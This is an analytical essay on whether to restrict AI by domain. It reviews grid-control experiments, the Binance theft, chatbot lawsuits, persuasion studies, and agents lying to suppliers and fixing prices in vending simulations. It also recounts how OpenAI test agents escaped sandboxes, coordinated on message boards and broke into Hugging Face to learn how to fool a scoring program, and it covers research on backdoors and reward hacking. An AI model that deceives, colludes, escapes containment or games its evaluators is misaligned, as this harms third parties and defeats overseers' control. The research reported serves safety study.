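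### Experiments on simulated grids and plants

Researchers give AI much more freedom in simulations, where a blackout harms nobody and they can count how often one happens.

Several experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) used it to train a controller inspired by AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. The controller changed the topology of a simulated grid to keep it running for up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes a step. It lasted 7,486 steps on average, about 26 days. An earlier controller lasted almost as long, 7,403 steps, after roughly 100,000 steps of training, compared with 40 million for the new one. The researchers improved the new controller further by rewarding it simply for keeping the grid running.

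An average of 26 days out of 28 means that some of the simulated grids collapsed before the end of the month. These tests are deliberately hard, so a real grid under the same controller would not necessarily fail as often.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) shows how hard it is to keep a simulated power grid running. Across 100 episodes of up to three weeks, the grid lasted about five and a half days on average if the controller did nothing. With a neural network controlling it, the grid lasted about 13 and a half days on average and ran to the end of 37 episodes. The researchers then trained two simpler models to imitate the network. One was a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests that an engineer can read. With the simpler models, the grid lasted more than 16 days on average and ran to the end of 59 episodes.

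The simpler controllers were easier to inspect and also performed better, which weakens the argument from verification for narrow systems. An operator may not have to accept an opaque model to get a good one. But the simpler controllers still failed in 41 of the 100 episodes, and someone who can read a decision tree may miss its mistakes.

LLMs do better when they help an operator than when they have to solve a grid problem themselves. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) reports a test of an assistant on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a computer model that takes in measurements from the real grid. When an operator asked a question, the LLM chose the analysis and its settings, and conventional software did the calculations. The assistant chose the right tools 96.5% of the time and successfully completed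 93.7% of 590 runs. The 118 tasks included simulations, multi-step work and deliberately hostile inputs.

The other 6.3%, about 37 runs, failed. That rate might be acceptable in an adviser, because an operator can often notice a poor answer and ask again, but it would be far too high for an agent that switched real lines.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a harder test, in which an LLM agent called GridDebugAgent tried to repair simulated grids that were breaking their operating limits. The agent proposed a change, saw its effect on the grid and tried again. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations from 497 to 237. The researchers recalculated the state of the grid after the agent had finished, so it could not pass by falsely claiming success.

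The agent's results got worse as the grids grew. It repaired 8 of 13 cases on a grid with 14 nodes (points where lines, generators or customers connect), 6 of 13 with 30 nodes and 3 of 13 with 57. National grids can have thousands of nodes. Part of the decline came from a cap on the number of steps, which the agent reached more often on larger grids, so a higher cap might help. But a dispatcher has limited time in an emergency, and an agent that needs many more attempts on a larger grid may be too slow even if it would eventually succeed.

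*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests for other ways such agents fail. Agents have a limited number of checks to find pairs of simultaneous faults that would overload the remaining lines on a simulated 39-node grid. The benchmark records whether an agent stops too early, makes claims without evidence, or finds a dangerous pair but cannot produce a remedy. In a first trial, the agents differed noticeably on all three measures. Stopping too early is especially dangerous for an operator who relies on the agent, because a short list of problems could mean either that the grid is safe or that the agent searched poorly.

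Results also vary a great deal between models. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) tested LLM agents that watched events in a modular production plant and chose the next control command, using 100 test cases, some routine and others exceptional. On the routine cases, the five models gave the correct command between 34% and 100% of the time. After further training on examples, the range was 61% to 100%, and one model rose from 53% to 99%. A regulator could therefore learn little from a claim that "LLMs" can or can't run a plant. But routine cases follow written procedures, and an ordinary program could carry out many of those. The stronger reason to use an LLM is to handle the exceptional cases, which engineers did not anticipate when they wrote the procedures.

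Experiments with nuclear equipment are at an earlier stage. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to live measurements from a test rig that imitates the flow of heat and coolant in a small reactor. When asked for a start-up procedure, the model recommended raising the power in steps of 5%, with a 30-second pause after each. When a situation was ambiguous, it asked for more information. The advice was plausible, but one start-up procedure is too little evidence to judge how often the model would be right, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. Mylonas and colleagues also cite NRT-Bench, in which researchers attack LLMs that operate a simulated nuclear plant. Added safeguards helped some models more than others.

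Whether 41 lost grids out of 100 is alarming depends on how many trained operators would have lost on the same simulated faults.

### Failures and attacks

Betz (2026) reported in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 and used one of the company's own AI tools during the attack. Most people would consider a cryptocurrency exchange a borderline case of critical infrastructure, but banks and utilities also give their engineers AI tools.

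*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives Binance's account of the attack. In June an engineer who worked on the company's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a doctored version of a common software installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned what jobs the engineer and several colleagues did. In September someone posing as a recruiter interviewed a second engineer, who downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious code onto a work computer.

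On October 20 the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it they compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. The first engineer's computer held a token for deploying software. Nine days later the attackers used the stolen credentials to launch a malicious program, and Binance's wallets sent out the money within about four minutes. The company has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls.

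Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element of the Binance hack. Segal says the other elements, including the fake recruiter and the overly broad permission to deploy software, were familiar and "none of it required a model". Segal calls the hack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

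This seems right but incomplete. The AI tool mattered because it let the attackers move from one computer to two others, and a conventional administration tool with the same access might have done so too. Segal's advice is also mostly conventional, including that engineers should run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine and never on a work computer. The theft is therefore better evidence for limiting what an AI tool can reach than for banning AI from a sector. It also shows a gap in versions of the proposal that restrict AI only in control systems and safety functions, because they would not have covered an engineer's office tool.

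An attack on office software can also stop a physical service. CleanTechnica's *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn't Happening* cites the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, in which hackers hit the billing system and never touched the pumps, but fuel still stopped flowing to the US East Coast.

Binance uses AI for defence too. *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), an entry in an OECD incident database, repeats the company's claim that more than 100 AI models helped block $10.53 billion in risky funds and 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts between early 2025 and early 2026. Subtracting the theft from this total would not give AI's net benefit, because some of the blocked transfers may have been harmless, simpler filters would have caught others, and the AI tool was only one of several causes of the theft. Still, an exchange that had to remove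 all its AI would lose those defences while its attackers could go on using AI.

One of the clearest failures without an attacker happened when Waymo cars stopped during San Francisco's power cut. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a large physical accident in power, gas or water to an operator's own AI. Jennifer Sensiba, writing in CleanTechnica in June 2026, also treats the first major disaster of this kind as still to come.

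That record is only partly reassuring because it could be luck, like five clean years for the grid agent in the earlier example, even when many operators' records are combined. If AI at 200 utilities caused an average of 1.5 serious accidents a year in total, independently of one another, there would still be a 5% chance of two years without any. The real record provides even less evidence, because most of the AI now in use only gives advice, and we can learn very little from that about how AI would perform with more control.

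AI's role in an accident may also go unrecognised. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. If a forecast or a maintenance ranking contributed to a failure, investigators might blame the operator who followed it or the transformer that broke. Utility Dive also reports that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI identified a risk in their "growing dependency" on it.

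### What each version would remove

Four of these systems show what would be lost today under the first four versions of the proposal. In the table, we assume that version 1 bans AI that learns from data and that the Swiss autopilot's predictions come from such AI.

| System in use | 1. No AI at all | 2. No general-purpose AI | 3. No autonomous control | 4. No AI in safety functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
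| Narrow models that forecast demand | Remove | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Document search at Diablo Canyon | Remove | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| TenneT's GridOptions | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Swissgrid's autopilot | Remove | Keep | Return to advice | Keep |

Version 1 would be the most disruptive because it would remove forecasting models whose errors operators already know how to handle. Version 2 would take away a nuclear plant's document search but let the autopilot keep acting without approval. Version 3 would affect few grid operators today, and Swissgrid could comply by restoring human approval. If the rule also covered transport, it would take Waymo's cars off the road.

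Version 4 would remove none of the four, because conventional equipment can still protect the grid if a forecast or an activation is wrong. It would affect plants whose local controllers already use small learned models to maintain a safe state.

The effect of version 5, which allows AI only after assurance, depends on whether it applies to systems already in service. Swissgrid could show a regulator more than a year of operating results. A utility that can't reconstruct what its AI did would have much less to show. Under a strict rule, it might have to switch off even a harmless maintenance tool until it had kept better records.

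## Are entertainment and sales low-stakes?

The proposal to leave AI largely unrestricted in entertainment and sales assumes that mistakes there do little harm. That is plainly true of a single bad film recommendation, less obviously true of a product with a billion users, and false of chatbots that people turn to for advice when they are ill or in despair.

### Small rates and very large numbers

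Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and, to take an invented rate, it seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year. It would then seriously harm 10,000 people a year, even though the risk to each user is very small.

Scale matters less when each error costs only a little money. The shopping assistant in the earlier example lost $200,000 a year through bad recommendations. If a thousand shops used it, together they would lose $200 million a year, which is still less than half the expected loss from the grid agent. The argument from scale therefore applies mainly to products that do grave harm to a small share of their users.

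Harm that rare is hard to detect. If a developer tested the chatbot on 10,000 people for a year before releasing it, there would be about a 90% chance that it seriously harmed none of them. After release, investigators would have to distinguish people harmed by the chatbot from people who would have suffered anyway. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people suffer the same kind of harm each year without the chatbot, and 11 in every 100,000 with it. Researchers would need to compare about 16 million users with 16 million similar non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

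Small benefits add up in the same way. If the chatbot also persuaded one user in 50,000 to see a doctor in time, it would help 20,000 people a year, twice as many as it harmed. So scale alone is not a reason to ban a product, but a regulator can't call a use low-stakes just because most of its mistakes are trivial.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how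 well it tests ChatGPT for safety.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the states' argument that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforces some users' delusions and helps others plan attacks. If they are right, the agreeableness that makes ChatGPT pleasant for most people also makes it dangerous for a few.

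OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it released ChatGPT for Teens, which has parental controls and stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversations. It also wants states to regulate the whole industry rather than one firm. Fortune notes that the incidents in the suits may all predate the August release. The states answer that the current version may be no safer. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

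No court has yet ruled on these claims. Even if the states prove every case, their cases would not show how often ChatGPT harms people, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well. But whether a use is low-stakes depends on how bad a single error can be, not on how often errors happen. If a chatbot helps a teenager plan a suicide, the teenager can die because of one conversation. A chatbot that talks to anyone about anything is therefore not a low-stakes use, even when its maker sells it as entertainment.

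### Shoppers who do not notice

Most AI in sales does nothing that serious. The worry is that it will manipulate customers, which Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and others used a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

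| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

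The last column shows the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The labels, the usual remedy for hidden advertising, made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Hiding the intent reduced persuasion more than labels did, because a chatbot that has to be subtle cannot push as hard, so a dishonest seller would have to give up some sales to avoid detection.

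The harm to each shopper was small, though. Participants could swap their book for a $1 bonus. Roughly two-thirds did, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. Persuasion changed which book people chose but had little effect on how much they valued it. Salvi and colleagues did not test loans or health supplements, where the same technique could do far more harm.

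### Political persuasion

The same chatbots can argue about politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

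Contrary to a common fear, giving the model information about the person it was talking to made little difference, adding less than one point to its persuasiveness. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the more claims a model made, the less accurate they tended to be. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is mildly encouraging, because a rule requiring accuracy might not make an honest campaign much less persuasive. Enforcing the rule would be harder, because a dishonest campaign might not need a leading AI company. The team also trained a scoring model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, and with its help a model small enough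 to run on a laptop was as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against elite debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI beat the 56 debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. In the fundraising test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers.

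The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human pace and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, since their suspicions had almost no relationship with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

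But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

These experiments measured people's opinions about policies rather than their votes, and the participants had agreed to take a paid survey. To see how much reach matters, suppose that one conversation in 50 changes someone's vote. A campaign that is behind by 100,000 votes would need to win over about 50,000 of its rival's voters, since each switch narrows the gap by two. That would take 2.5 million conversations, many of them with people who don't want to talk, and the rival could use AI as well. If the campaign is behind by only 1,000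 votes, 25,000 conversations would be enough. AI persuasion is therefore most dangerous in very close contests, where small influences such as advertising or the weather could also decide the result.

### Training models to win customers and voters

In the experiments described so far, researchers told models to persuade people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether models would become deceptive if developers simply rewarded them for succeeding. They gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. For each one, a model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who explained their reactions and chose the version they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In a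 second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

The researchers measured success by how often each trained model beat its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement. Another AI model checked the texts for deception and other harmful content. The table gives the results for the second training method.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
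|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

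Harmful content became more common in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

El and Zou summarise their results in percentages that sound more alarming. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that increased the win rate by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% rise came from the method in the table, and it is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. When the researchers repeated the check on the untrained model's pitches, the count varied by as many as eight. The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation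 in Qwen's social media posts is much more convincing, since it means about 49 false posts instead of 17.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but disinformation in elections did not change on average. Real shoppers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains were not limited to the simulation. But a simulated customer can't receive a watch, discover that its case is plastic, and then return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish lies, which would make training on their reactions less harmful.

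The experiment shows that a company can make a model more deceptive without meaning to, though the effect in sales was small. Developers have been more cautious about politics than commerce. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no similar restriction for sales or social media.

### AI shopkeepers

AI agents can also run a shop, though in early 2025 they did it badly. *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave models a simulated vending machine business, and even the best models failed disastrously in some runs, often because an agent acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't.

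The AI company Anthropic then tried a real shop in its San Francisco office, with its model Claude as a shopkeeper called Claudius. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and the company concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Claudius was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign an onion futures contract, which a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

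In both cases a member of staff pointed out the problem and the agent backed down. This is good evidence for the proposal's view that sales are low-stakes. The shop's mistakes were funny, inexpensive and easy to reverse, and Anthropic learned from them. A company could hardly let an agent running a power grid make mistakes so that it could learn from them.

More recent agents make more money but cause a different problem, deception. Andon Labs, the testing company that helped run Claudius's shop, now gives each model $500 and a simulated year to earn as much as it can. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 took about a fifth off the prices it had paid and told a new supplier that these were its old supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding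 duplicate shipments in its own notes. The testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

Some agents also fixed prices. When several models ran competing vending machines, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The newer Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. This suggests that developers may be able to train models not to collude, although Andon Labs does not say why Opus 5.5 behaved differently.

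Dishonesty does not seem to be necessary for profit. The highest earner, GPT-6 Astra, made an average of $15,515 and never lied. GPT-6 Sol lied and came second with $14,428, while Opus 5.5 lied and made only $9,235. These results don't fit a simple reading of *Moloch's Bargain*, in which success and deception rise together. But six runs per model are weak evidence either way, and a company choosing an agent by its earnings alone could easily pick a dishonest one.

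The stakes of price fixing depend on how many shops use the same agent. One vending machine that overcharges for cola is a nuisance. To take an invented figure, if agents in shops across a country cost 100 million households an extra $50 each per year, the total would be $5 billion a year, as much as one failure of the grid agent in the earlier example. Still, nobody would lose heating or hospital care, and a court could order the shops to repay some of the money.

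Real AI businesses are far smaller than that. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own companies and try to make a profit from real customers. The early companies, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had each made at most four sales, and all were losing money.

Buyers are also adopting AI, and Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of US consumers made a purchase with its help in December 2025. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, update customer records and draft summaries in a user's email. When an agent can spend money and send messages for its user, how much harm its mistakes can do depends on what it can access. An agent limited to a $50 gift card can waste at most $50, but one with access to someone's savings and email could empty the account or send a private medical letter to the wrong person. A rule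 based on fields would class both of those mistakes as "sales" or "office work".

### Can people correct these harms in time?

Someone can accept all of this and still support a domain limit. Harm from chatbots and sales agents mostly affects one person at a time. Journalists, researchers and courts can notice the early cases, and developers can change the product before there are many more, while power and hospitals keep running. A long blackout harms millions of people at once and disables the telephones, pumps and payment systems they need to recover.

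This is a good reason to worry more about the grid. Developers can also correct a chatbot quickly. Because its users share one model, it can fail for many of them at once, but when it runs on the developers' own servers, they can change it for every user in a day.

Companies do not always want to make the repair, though, and courts are slow. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims from nearly every state by paying $18 billion and strengthening protections for children. If a remedy from OpenAI took as long, a chatbot with the hypothetical rate of one serious harm per 100,000 users would harm about 30,000 people between the lawsuit and the remedy. OpenAI did move faster with its version for teenagers, which came out about two months after Florida became the first state to sue the company.

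The reply mostly holds for manipulation in shops. Shoppers can't be relied on to notice the influence, but Salvi and colleagues detected it easily by comparing groups of shoppers. A regulator with access to a company's chatbot and its instructions could do the same. Most customers can return a product or get their money back, and a law could require extra checks before an AI system sells loans or medicines.

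It holds less well for elections. AI's influence on opinion fades within months, but a campaign only needs it to last until polling day. If investigators discover the manipulation a year later, the winner may already have passed laws and appointed judges, and a country can rarely hold the vote again. It is more reassuring that campaigns struggle to get millions of people into long political conversations. That could change if people start asking a chatbot how to vote, since the chatbot's developer would then have the audience that campaigns lack. Monitoring wouldn't be much use unless it happened before the election.

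The reply is weakest for suicide. Families and courts can see these deaths, and a developer can make later conversations safer, but that does not help the person who died. A supporter of the proposal could fairly answer that a blackout also kills people, and more of them at once, but a chatbot is not low-stakes just because a blackout is worse. A chatbot that advises people in crisis does not belong on a list of permitted uses without evidence that its safeguards work. Requiring that evidence amounts to applying version 5, AI only after assurance, to a consumer product.

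## Would confinement contain a dangerous AI?

An AI system can do damage by making a mistake in its job, as when a dispatch model overloads a power line. It can also do damage by acting outside its job, such as by breaking into a computer that nobody told it to touch. A domain limit prevents mistakes in a control room by giving the model no job there. It protects against the second danger only if the AI stays where people put it, which some of OpenAI's agents failed to do in July 2026.

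### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact one another, but they could install software from an in-house server. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, and the other was a stronger research model. OpenAI had weakened both models' usual refusal to hack to measure the most they could do.

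OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed. Agents had started leaving messages for each other on the in-house server in May, during training, and some had reached the internet. On July 4 their traffic crashed the server. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

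The evaluation organisation METR investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

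Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the program worked, so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI (2026) had described the attack in July as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

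METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR judged that the report notes every important removal. The exact numbers may therefore be a little off, but OpenAI and METR agree on the main events.

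None of this happened in critical infrastructure, and a law that kept AI out of power stations would have allowed all of it. Hugging Face had not given these agents any job. A water company that uses no AI could be attacked in the same way if its computers are connected to the internet.

The likelihood of such an attack is harder to estimate. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and had switched off safeguards that apply to its customers' agents. When it later tested a model with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The agents were also pursuing a test score, which they could not have obtained from a waterworks. Some agents refused to join in, and one ended its reasoning with "We won't" after calling the attack "clearly unethical."

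A hundredfold reduction might not be enough, though. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Such a reduction would have cut the 700 attackers to seven, and it took only one agent to set up the main message board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

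### Routes around the limit

An AI system could also affect a power station or waterworks without breaking in, most simply through code it writes. For example, a supplier might use AI to write the software for a pump controller. The finished controller would contain no AI model, so a water company could install it even under the strictest version of the proposal.

If the AI made an honest mistake, this route would be less worrying than it sounds, because engineers can test the program before they install it. A flaw that the AI planted on purpose would be harder to find, since it might take effect only in rare conditions. There seems to be no public record of a model doing this to a control system, but researchers have built models with similar hidden behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well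 until a trigger appeared. Further safety training did not always remove the bad behaviour, and sometimes taught the models to hide it better. A model like that could pass its tests by writing sound code and still plant flaws in the code it wrote for a customer.

A dangerous AI could also reach critical infrastructure through a supplier. A utility may rent computers from a cloud company and buy its billing software from another company, and both may use AI agents to maintain their systems. The attack on Hugging Face shows how one company's weakness can become another's. Before the agents reached Hugging Face, they took over an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and they later used it as a base. They also used accounts on other services to relay traffic and store data. A legislature could extend the domain limit to a utility's suppliers, but those companies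 have suppliers too, and the limit could soon cover much of the software industry.

AI might also persuade someone to give it access. Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced system could manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access or authority. The persuasion experiments with voters and shoppers make this plausible, although persuading someone to choose a sponsored book is very different from persuading them to hand over a password. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another rejected the idea. The agents did persuade each other, however. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

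The last route is AI research, which Stix and colleagues count as high-stakes partly because AI that speeds up its own development could become much more capable very quickly. The official lists of critical sectors were not written with AI laboratories in mind, so a domain limit based on them could easily leave out the laboratories, where the most capable models first run, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. But a ban on using AI in AI research would also stop developers from using agents in safety tests such as ExploitGym, which OpenAI ran to decide which safeguards its models needed.

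### Can training for a harmless job make a model dangerous?

Several experiments cast doubt on an argument that a supporter of confinement might make, that a model trained only for harmless work would have no reason to break into anything. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the existing model further, on a narrow set of examples that taught it to write code with security holes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

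The model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, so the 6% figure is a fairer estimate.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same unsafe code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The model had apparently learned more from the seeming intention behind the code than from the code itself, since a helpful assistant doesn't secretly give its users unsafe programs.

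The 2026 study looked for the cause inside a model and found a pattern of internal activity that was common to training on four unrelated subjects and was there before the training began. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also made broad misalignment worse. The model may have no internal separation that matches a legal distinction between uses such as shops and power stations.

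*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the effect with different training data, including bad medical advice, and in models trained to reason step by step. But many models don't show it. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code and ran each comparison twice. Two models became clearly more misaligned with insecure code both times, and three others did so once. The two that did so both times each had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is worrying if the aim is to confine the most advanced AI.

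The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early. The model would have kept at least 90% of the skill in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested different training schedules for one narrow task and found no strong runs that improved broad alignment while learning the task equally well. Early stopping takes little extra work and is worth doing, but a regulator should not assume that it always works.

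Developers would rarely teach a model to write insecure code on purpose. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, happens by accident and is much more common. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of low-stakes cheating. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the models found new ways to cheat in new settings, and some of them misbehaved more broadly. Schreiber and Goldstein add that the broader effect was weak or absent in the two Qwen models that Taylor and colleagues tested.

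The experiment closest to the proposal tested whether cheating that does little harm leads to cheating that does a lot. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) used 8,993 tasks written by AI models. In one, an agent flew a drone through a burned warehouse and earned a point for every hot spot it found. It could raise its score by lighting new fires with the drone's torch and deleting the evidence. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm, such as a wrong forecast that left someone out in the rain. They then tested it on tasks where cheating, such as forging an eviction notice, did serious harm.

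Training on good behaviour can also go wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on advice that was right in its own setting. For example, after learning that scientists should keep and share research data, the models more often gave app developers similar advice about users' private data. The researchers call this context confusion.

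| Further training | Tested on | Bad responses before | Bad responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
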